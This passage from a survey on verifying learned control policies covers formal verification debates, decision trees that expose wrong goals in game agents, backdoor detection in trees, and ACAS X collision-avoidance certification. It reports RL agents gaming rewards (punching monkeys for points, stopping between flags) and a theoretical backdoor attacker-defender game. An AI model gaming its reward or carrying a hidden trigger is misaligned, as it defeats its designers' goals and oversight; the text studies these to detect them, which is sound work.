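The most serious AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which Dickson argues are too complex to model precisely. Researchers would also need extremely detailed initial measurements for such a model. Anyone who relied on a proof about a machine would have to keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it matched the one in the proof. That last objection applies directly to masked misalignment, where something other than the tree in the safety file drives the vehicle.

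A commenter on Dickson's post objects that it attacks more ambitious proposals than the ones researchers made. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating the human body.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro's main reply is that engineers should design systems that can be verified. Bridge builders have no perfect model of a bridge, but they have design rules with known limits, and bridges built by those rules can last for centuries. Software could prove that a new design follows the rules. Another commenter responds that the rules work because bridge builders want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse.

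Learned policies fall somewhere between these cases. The warehouse network isn't trying to defeat the requirements, but training favours any behaviour that earns reward, whether or not the designers intended it. Requirements that work well for conscientious engineers may therefore be too loose for a training algorithm.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, argues that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, the model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, without predicting its exact value. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model with incoming data and switches to a backup controller when the two diverge.

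This approach suits the warehouse fairly well. A cautious model would include people in any clothing and braking values from wet to dry floors. The vest tree would then fail the requirement to brake for every person, even if nobody had thought about vests. But a model that includes people stepping out from behind shelving directly in front of the vehicle is too cautious, because no moving vehicle could pass verification.

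A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee. The point about monitoring is unconvincing because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. The doubt about feasibility is more serious, though it applies less to a vehicle on a single site than to an AI system that talks to millions of people.

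Verifying software is less disputed. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write formally verified tools and programs, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also moved its programme towards software. ARIA (2025) describes a shift from controlling physical systems to a broader toolkit that includes software and hardware verification, and *Safeguarded AI* reports a further focus on cybersecurity from May 2026. The agency attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, not to objections like Dickson's. Still, specifications are often easier to write in cybersecurity. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

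### When proofs become cheap

Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling and specification. By 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro could cite a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. In a 2026 funding call, ARIA asks for the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can now verify, given advances in AI and formal methods. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* notes that checking software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it, and aims to close that gap with AI-enabled modelling and verification.

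The warehouse company should therefore find it easier to prove things about a tree. But it still has to decide what to prove, and it has only a general idea of what driving safely among people means. A better prover would prove "brakes for every vest" just as readily. If an engineer asked an AI system to list everything it could prove about the tree, the safety file could fill with true theorems that aren't about people.

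Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with the specification by proposing candidates, criticising them and generating cases where two of them differ. A solver comparing "brake for every vest" with "brake for every person" could quickly produce two such cases, a vest on a coat hook and a visitor in a dark jacket. An engineer who saw both would know which requirement the company had meant, and the vest tree would fail it. But a person or an AI system would first have to propose "brake for every person".

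## Finding a wrong goal by reading the rules

A solver checks only the requirements someone has written down. A person who reads the rules might notice a fault that nobody thought to forbid, such as a decision tree that tests for vests but never for people. Researchers have found wrong goals this way in a few games, though not always in rules extracted from a network.

### The agent that followed the wall

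The lava agent in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* came from SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. The agent sees a 3-by-3 patch of a grid, and each test in its tree checks whether a particular object is on a particular square of it. Together, these tests made the agent keep an empty square on its left, so that it followed the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. None of them steered it towards the goal, which it reached because the wall led to the corner where the goal always was.

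When the goal and the lava moved, the agent got stuck. Retraining it with both placed at random produced a tree that recognises the goal and walks into it. Other kinds of policy trained on the original grid had the same problem, but nobody could have seen the fault by looking at a network's weights.

This tree was the policy itself, so there was no extraction step that could have lost information. The thesis argues that extracted trees are weaker evidence because they often play much worse than the networks they come from. Its average scores over 25 test runs, with extracted trees that could check up to eight conditions per decision, partly support this.

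| Task | Network | Tree extracted from a network | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −150 | −57 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Lava grid | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.939 |

On the lava grid itself, the extracted tree lost no performance. The extracted tree might well contain the wall-following rule too, but the case study examines only the directly trained tree, and trees with equal scores can follow different rules.

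### A shortcut in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a wrong goal in a tree they had extracted from a network. Their agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, and fixed formulas turn it into relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER then extracts the tree from the network.

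In Pong, the researchers traced the tree's decision at a single moment of play. The agent was choosing its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignoring the ball. They then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, which earlier work on the game had missed. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

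To test this reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The tree-based agents and ordinary networks that play from the raw picture both fell to about the level of random play, so the fault found through the tree was not limited to the network the tree came from. Heat maps of the ordinary networks' inputs had not revealed the fault, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the networks' play look sensible.

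To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents, which could then play with or without a visible opponent. The score in the ordinary game could not have revealed the fault, because it averaged 17.2 before the correction and 17.5 after it, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play.

Extracting the rules did expose the wrong goal here, but partly by luck. The ball and the paddle were almost interchangeable in the data, so CART could have picked the ball, and the tree would then have looked fine. Clear labels also helped. A reader can easily see that a question about "the vertical distance between the paddles" is odd, but might miss the same shortcut if it were spread over several questions about raw coordinates. The trees also played worse in six of nine games without ready-made relations like this distance,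 because a tree can't compute a distance internally as a network can.

Reading the rules mattered less in Kangaroo, another of their games, because anyone watching can see the problem. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the agents learned to punch monkeys on the bottom floor, which earns more points. An extra reward for moving towards the baby fixed this.

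A correction can also go wrong. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the flags, to encourage the agent to ski between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so the researchers also had to reward speed.

### Rules for part of a policy

A reader may not need a complete tree. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) record a trained network's choices and extract separate rules about what it does or avoids in common situations. In a version of Pac-Man, for example, one rule was that the agent avoids going north when a wall is there.

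The researchers then generalise each rule with a statement about how the agent's action should change when the situation changes. For example, if the maze is turned 90 degrees, the agent should avoid going east when there is a wall to the east. They force the network to obey the generalised rule. If its score rises, the network had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in a related one. They found such weaknesses in all eleven of their test environments, six based on Pac-Man and five on motorway driving.

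For the warehouse vehicle, the extracted rule might be "brake when there is an outline and a vest ahead", and the engineer might state that "clothing should make no difference". The generalised rule would then stop the vehicle for the visitor in the dark jacket, and the score would rise if the simulator contained such visitors. The engineer has to think of clothing, but doesn't have to suspect that the network relies on it. This is easier than spotting a missing question in a large tree, and it works on the network itself. However, Tappler and colleagues discard rules that seldom apply, so the first step could still remove a fault that appears only in rare states.

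### Changing the game instead

Engineers can also look for shortcuts without any rules, by changing the environment and watching how the agent behaves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this for Atari games with more than 200 changes, most of which make the game easier. They couldn't edit the games' proprietary code, so they overwrote values in the game's memory as it ran. In Pong, they froze the opponent whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped all the cars.

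An agent that fails at a harder version of a game may just not be good enough, but failing at an easier version suggests that it never learned the game in the way people assumed. To check that the changes made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people practise one game each, play it for 15 minutes, and then play a changed version for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The performance of IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that play from the screen image, fell by more than half in 10 of them.

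Delfosse and colleagues' tree-based agents held up better, with losses of under 30% in 9 of the 15 games, partly because colour changes don't affect an agent that receives a list of objects. But the agents still did badly after most changes to how a game works, so making a policy readable doesn't by itself make it pursue the right goal.

Blüml and colleagues describe these failures as misalignment, which is probably too broad, because an agent that has never seen a stationary car may simply be confused by one. In CoinRun, the agents ran competently past the coin, which is much better evidence of a wrong goal than a low score is. Changing a game can show that something is wrong, and a readable tree helps people work out what. In Pong, the researchers read the tree first and used it to decide what to change in the game.

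For the warehouse company, the easiest version of this test is to change the clothes of the people in the simulator. This tests the network that drives the vehicle without using a tree, so a tree that shows no fault can't hide one in the network. Someone has to think of varying the clothes, but trying many random changes is much easier than guessing the right one.

### People checking a transparent model

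In the successful cases, the readers were researchers who knew the game well and were looking for something odd. Experiments with other readers are less encouraging.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that added up either two or eight weighted features. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. All saw the same apartments, and the formulas' predictions were almost always the same, so only the presentation differed.

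People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they were no more inclined to follow it than people who saw only the eight-feature formula's predictions, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 higher than the same one with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result replicated in a second experiment with prices scaled down to normal American levels.

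The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where people made their own estimate before they saw the formula. In the fourth, some people got a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

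The participants were members of the public reading a price formula, so the results may not carry over to engineers reading a decision tree. The task also differed from an audit because participants judged one case at a time. The researchers used the formula more like auditors. They could see that it put too much weight on bathrooms, so they designed the apartment with three bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. An engineer could likewise read "vest: brake" in a tree and then make up a case of a person without a vest. It would be a mistake to show the engineer only ordinary warehouse scenes, with the tree's reasoning beside each, and expect the fault to stand out.

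### People checking formal rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, ran a test closer to an audit. They gave 62 people the rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "between steps 5 and 10, always stay out of this area". Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rules or some plan that obeyed them could lose.

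Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. The rules were short, with at most 49 symbols, and participants earned more money for correct answers.

People were usually right about sound rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find a plan that wins, without looking for one that loses. Somebody who reads the vehicle's tree this way would follow the path for a worker in a vest, see that the vehicle brakes, and approve the tree.

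Each set of rules appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. People preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. However, the 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong, so an expert's confidence would be a poor reason to trust a review.

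Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic rules interpretable. None had tested that claim on anyone other than the papers' own authors, so researchers had apparently not checked it before.

They suggest showing people several sets of rules and asking which is right, or showing examples of what the rules allow. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses a similar idea to write specifications. A person labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it, and the method can start with millions of candidates. A warehouse manager who couldn't read a formula could easily reject a run in which the vehicle hits a visitor. But the candidates would still have to include one that distinguishes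 vests from people, or no run would show the difference.

### Readability without readers

Because testing people is slow and expensive, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measurements to use instead. They distilled existing networks into about 40,000 policies, including trees, weighted sums and small networks. They used the time each policy needs to choose an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

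These measurements are meaningful only if the policies are in the same form. A network may run quickly because its software does thousands of multiplications at once, but that doesn't make it easy to follow. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. Before this step, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements whatever their size. After it, the rankings broadly agreed with earlier studies of human readers. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

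In the smaller drone trees, an auditor can find out why a drone turned left by following at most 15 questions, but may have to read all 1,800 or so to look for a wrong goal. Papers that praise trees because each decision is easy to trace are often describing the first task, which is easier.

Neither measurement shows whether a reader would notice a wrong goal. The programs "if vest, brake" and "if outline, brake" take about the same time to run and differ in length by three characters.

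Engineers can make a large tree easier to read by pruning it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that trees converted from trained policies often remain too complex for people to understand. Their method proposes cuts, partly based on how often the policy uses each part of the tree, and reruns the policy to measure how each cut changes its score. Like the pruning of converted networks, this could remove a rarely used branch for visitors. But the edits can be audited, so a reader could start by checking the removed branches.

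### Language models as readers

The reader could also be a language model. Kohler and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to have a language model explain a policy, and to measure the policy's readability by how well the model predicts the text. They rejected this method as too slow for tens of thousands of policies.

*Pando* (2026) tests a harder skill. It trains language models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following randomly generated decision trees with ten named pieces of information as inputs. AI agents then try to work out which information drives a model's decisions when the model gives no explanation or a misleading one. Their answers are easy to mark because the correct tree is known. The trees are at most four questions deep, with no more than 15 questions in total, because current agents reach their limit at about that depth.

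That result shows how hard it is to recover rules from behaviour and internals, which is what extraction is supposed to do, but not how well a language model would read an already extracted tree. To measure that, researchers could plant a wrong goal in a large tree, give a model the tree and a description of the task, and count how often it finds the fault. They should also include sound trees, to see whether the model tends to approve trees, as people do, or raises false alarms.

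The result would depend on the description. If the description included the site rule that everyone wears a vest, the model could approve the vest tree, as a solver would under the same assumption.

### Noticing a strange input from its path

A different approach is to leave the tree unread and watch how it handles each input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove that this works for decision trees under certain conditions. They study backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a function misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger. Their result concerns a game between an attacker and a defender:

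1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from f on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

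For decision trees, the defender can win almost every time by counting how many questions an input passes through and flagging the input if the count is unusually high.

To see why, suppose every input is a string of yes-or-no answers and all strings are equally likely. A random input then has a 2⁻ᵈ chance of reaching a given leaf d questions deep. If f has 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf 20 or more questions deep is at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%.

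Suppose the trigger passes through a questions in f and b questions in f*. Any input that matches the trigger on all those questions ends at the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree about it too. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, and this share can't exceed ε. If ε is one in a trillion, a + b must be at least 40. The attacker chose f before knowing the trigger, so a is almost certainly below 20, which means b must be above 20. An alarm set at 20 questions in f* will catch the trigger and will rarely go off for anything else.

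A tree needs many conditions to single out an exception that applies to almost no cases. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, and the defender needs no examples of correct behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient check works for all circuits, which are built from logic gates, if certain standard cryptographic tools exist. An attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether it treats one input as a special case. Neural networks are more like circuits than like trees in this respect, so the result is a formal reason to prefer trees. But it describes the worst case, a deliberate attack, and nothing in ordinary training favors such scrambling.

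The theorem doesn't help much with the visitor in the dark jacket, because the vest rule isn't an exception to a sound rule. If the first question in the tree is whether there is a vest ahead, and "no" leads straight to "drive on", the visitor's case reaches the same leaf as an empty aisle after one question, by a path that doesn't look strange.

The conditions are also far from those in a warehouse. The proof requires all inputs to be equally likely, but real readings are correlated, and an extracted tree may use long paths for steering in common situations. Christiano and colleagues suspect that something similar could work for other distributions but haven't proved it. The proof also requires the trigger to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the change. But training tends to go wrong on the kinds of input it left out, rather than on random ones.

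Path length might be more useful for finding a fault that really is an exception, such as failing to brake for visitors only in dim aisles. The tree needs extra tests to pick out the dim aisles, so engineers short of time could start with its longest and least used paths. This would work only if extraction had preserved the exception.

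## Aircraft collision avoidance: an optimised policy certified as fixed tables

Aviation has the closest precedent for certifying an optimised policy as fixed rules. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and advises them to climb or descend, or not to. It looks up its advice in a large numeric table. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says this table "can be standardized, certified, and given to manufacturers".

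To produce this table, engineers wrote a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a list of penalties, and a program calculated which action had the lowest penalty in each situation in the model. The table wasn't extracted from a neural network, so ACAS X can't show whether extraction preserves a wrong goal. It does show how people can check a policy that nobody wrote by hand and that is far too big to read.

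The technical standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, took effect in February 2020, but the system does not yet have a long service record, and it is less clear how many aircraft use it. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European approval followed in March 2025 and that ACAS Xa is now replacing the older system as airlines renew their equipment. However, FAA slides from 2022 or later list no certifications under the standard. A 2026 US bill, as summarised by the House Armed Services Committee, would have a committee consider "an anticipated certification deadline".

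### From costs to a table

The older system, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand over decades and assumes that pilots respond in a fixed way. In 2002, one crew over Überlingen, Germany, received a TCAS alert to climb, but the pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend. TCAS didn't reverse its advice to the other aircraft, and the two collided.

ACAS X uses probabilities to allow for such behaviour. Its model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state and the penalty for each step. A near mid-air collision has a very large penalty. Issuing an advisory has a small one, which increases if the system reverses an advisory or demands a steeper climb.

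Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The expected cost of action a in state s is

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × C*(s′),

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and C*(s′) is the cost of the best action there. The program starts with the final moment, when either the aircraft have collided or they haven't. It uses those costs to work out the best actions one step earlier, and repeats this until it has filled the table.

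Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. If the chance of a collision is 2% with a climb advisory and 10% without, the expected penalties are 201 and 1,000, so the table contains a climb advisory. If the chance is zero with the advisory and 1 in 20,000 without, the expected penalties are 1 and 0.5, so the table contains no advisory. The penalties therefore determine how much collision risk the system allows to avoid disturbing the crew.

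The calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer, so designers could easily change the costs and try again. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson describe first optimising for safety and few alerts, then tuning the system to be acceptable in normal operations. The team tested each version on more than 100,000 recorded encounters, as well as on artificial encounters and airport procedures, and ran stress tests. Experts reviewed the results and chose what to change next. After six runs, ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and 40% fewer alerts. The final costs thus partly reflect the experts' reactions to the system's behaviour.

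ACAS X's remaining weakness was with aircraft approaching parallel runways, for which it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS in the tests. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced this to the model, which didn't explicitly include parallel approaches.

### Comparing the table with a proof

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a later version of the table as part of its development. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a near collision. They define a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They couldn't prove that the table prevents every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any advisory to help.

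For example, suppose an aircraft in level flight gets the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required rate after about 3 seconds, and from then on its height gain after t seconds is

25t − 25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet.

If an intruder at the original height comes within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds, the aircraft is 211 feet above it and the advisory is safe. If it comes that close after 5 seconds, the gap is only 86 feet and the advisory isn't safe.

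Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no near collision can occur in their model if the aircraft start in a safe region and the system issues only advisories that are safe at the time. The formulas for the safe region leave quantities such as the pilot's delay as symbols, so engineers can reuse them when the table changes. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the approach to several actors who decide independently, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the safe regions to test a way of carrying proofs over to revised models.

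The researchers then compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points, excluding only one recently added advisory. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, they found counterexamples at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion. At each of these, the table's advisory was outside its safe region although a safe alternative existed.

The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory would have been safe, so it isn't a safety score. Some points are much more likely to occur than others, so the 2.3% isn't the chance of danger in flight either. The model is conservative because it rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even though ACAS X would have corrected its advice later in many of the counterexamples. But the proof covers only aircraft that don't turn and intruders that hold a steady course.

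In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 180 feet per second. One, the intruder, is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the other is climbing at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the lower aircraft levels off and the intruder descends onto it about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers began to improve.

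In another counterexample, the table gives no advisory when an intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. An immediate descent would prevent the near collision, but a pilot without an advisory might climb for another second, and after that no available advisory would prevent it.

Jeannin and colleagues passed such cases to the developers, who improved the design as a result. The researchers also discussed how to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself. For example, the optimisation could penalise advisories outside the safe regions heavily enough to rule them out, or a final check could replace them in flight, much like Zhu and colleagues' shield.

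### What a reader could have found

People can inspect slices of the table, although its 648 billion entries are too many to read. Kochenderfer and colleagues plot the best advisory against the height difference and the time to a possible collision. In a simplified version, there are no alerts in the last 5 seconds, because the model is built on the assumption that pilots take exactly 5 seconds to respond, which makes later alerts useless. An expert could notice this gap and trace it to the assumption. The late alerts appear when the model allows for immediate responses.

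The system also sometimes delays its alert when the aircraft are at almost the same height, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay turned out to be sensible, because waiting can show which aircraft will end up higher and prevent a bad advisory. So a reader who flags everything odd will also flag good decisions.

The "do not climb" fault would be harder to find by reading the tables, because not climbing seems prudent with traffic above. The advice looks wrong only when someone calculates where both aircraft will be 20 seconds later. An expert might well object to the missing advisory for the intruder 150 feet away, but would first have to find that entry.

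The automated comparison has gaps too. Most real states fall between grid points, where ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points, and the advisory with the best blended score may not be the best at any of those points. The comparison also leaves out adjustments that the system makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground. Checking the table's advisories also wouldn't lead anyone to question the altitudes below which ACAS Xa withholds alerts. In 2026, the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, recommended that the FAA study whether it could lower those altitudes.

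### Turning the table into networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table for turns takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers shrank it by a factor of 180, but older aircraft computers need it to be below about 120 MB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained a neural network to copy the table, which is the reverse of extraction.

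The network was 2.4 MB, and its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. Decision trees of up to 100 MB differed at over 6%, so rules aren't always the more compact form. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had fewer near collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 compared with 1.55. Julian and colleagues think this is because the network smooths out the jumps between grid points.

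But the network was 50 times slower, so they replaced it with 45 small ones. At first, the small networks had more near collisions than an updated version of the table (1.85 per 10,000 compared with 1.47). Changes to the training brought their rate down to 1.45.

The networks are least accurate in the states that matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five commonly used ACAS Xu networks. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states that need no advisory, but in only 57% to 70% of those that need a turn. Part of the gap may come from different versions of the tables, since Boniol and colleagues' tables have about 450 million states and Julian and colleagues' had 120 million.

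### Proofs about the networks

A network that replaces the table must be checked separately. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that treats a network as a system of equations and searches for an input that breaks a stated property. They used it to check ten properties of ACAS Xu networks, including one that the network must advise a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

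Each of these properties concerns a single decision, but a series of reasonable decisions can still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters. They rounded the states to a grid and worked backwards from near collisions, one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft out of range. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight.

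The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and replaying it without rounding confirmed the result. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Random testing would rarely find such cases. When the height difference was changing, 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of only 0.07 near collisions. Bak and Tran ran the networks but not the table, so these faults could have come from the table or from the compression.

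The tables don't always satisfy the Reluplex properties either. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the five ACAS Xu tables, one for each possible previous advisory, and four properties failed on at least one table. Katz and colleagues had proved the properties for only some of the 45 networks, so some of these failures may be in areas that the original proofs didn't cover. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the property should be the standard.

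### Copies that match the table exactly

Engineers can combine a network with part of the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026) ran networks at every grid point of two simplified systems and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none.

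The networks were right at 99.65% of the grid points for horizontal advisories and 97.77% for vertical ones. In the vertical system, the corrections for the other 2.23% take up 221 of its 223 MiB. A full version would be much larger, because the real systems have far more states. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point would meet several of the EU aviation regulator's objectives for learning assurance. The guarantee covers only the grid points, and the system rounds every other state to the nearest grid point.

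Boniol and colleagues use a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram is like a decision tree with identical branches merged, and it is compact because large areas of the table have the same advisory. The figures below are for one of the five ACAS Xu tables.

| Form | Memory | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Reference |
| Networks | 0.5 MB | 57–70% where a turn is needed, in the networks tested |
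| Networks with stored corrections | At least 65 MB | Complete within the region checked |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | Complete at every grid point |

The diagrams are small partly because they store only the chosen advisory, not the scores behind it. Without those scores, they can't handle several intruders at once. Even the reduced diagrams are hard to read (one has 483,638 nodes), but software can check them exactly.

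Like a tree converted exactly from a network, these copies keep every fault of the original.

For now, ACAS Xu is closer to use than the neural networks trained to copy it. Unmanned Airspace reports that FAA equipment standards effective from February 2026 include radar functions to support ACAS Xu. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) calls for new standards and certification processes before aircraft rely on machine learning for tasks like collision avoidance.

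### Where a wrong goal could enter

ACAS X can be optimised for the wrong goal if its designers choose the wrong costs or leave something out of the model, as they did with parallel runways. But it is much less prone to goal misgeneralisation, because dynamic programming calculates an action for every state on the grid, however rarely that state occurs.

If the warehouse company used this method, its model would include the outline and vest readings separately and heavily penalise hitting a person. The program would then compute an action for a visitor without a vest, even if one came only once a year. If the company assumed in the model that everyone wears a vest, the table could have the same fault as the network, but an auditor could find that assumption written down. The method works for collision avoidance because a few numbers describe an encounter, but the company couldn't make a table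 of every possible camera image.

The checks on ACAS X also relied on having something to check against, which is usually missing for a learned policy. Jeannin and colleagues had equations of flight and the undisputed requirement that aircraft should not collide. Christensen and colleagues had an intended advisory for every grid point, so they could find and correct every mistake their networks made at those points.

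## Qualifying the tools that generate code

Before a decision tree can control anything, it has to become a program. Usually a code generator turns the tree into source code in a language such as C, and a compiler turns that code into instructions for the processor. Either tool can make mistakes. Suppose the warehouse tree brakes when a person's outline is within 3.2 metres, but the code generator drops the decimals. The threshold becomes 3 metres, and the vehicle drives on when someone is 3.1 metres away. Inspecting the network or the tree won't reveal this fault, because it is in neither of them.

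A checking tool can also do harm by missing an error that somebody relied on it to find. Regulators therefore want evidence about both kinds of tool. In aviation, producing that evidence is called tool qualification.

### Software levels and tool levels

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA. A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises both in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) as an acceptable but not compulsory way to meet European airworthiness rules.

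DO-178C assigns software a level according to the worst effect of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. The level depends on how the software is used. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) describes three systems that use the same neural network to recognise airport signs. A system that reads the signs out to the pilot is level D, because the pilot can still see them. One that brakes at a "do not enter" sign could be level C, because the pilot can override it. One that guides an aircraft with no pilot is level B or A, depending on the aircraft.

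The evidence required for a tool depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets (Pothon, 2015, *Dissimilar tools*). Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as code generators, because they could insert an error. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could fail to detect an error. Suppose a solver proves that a tree brakes for every outline. If the engineers use the proof only as evidence of that property, the solver falls under criterion 3. If they also use the proof to justify skipping another check, such as a set of tests, the solver falls under criterion 2.

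The combination gives a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

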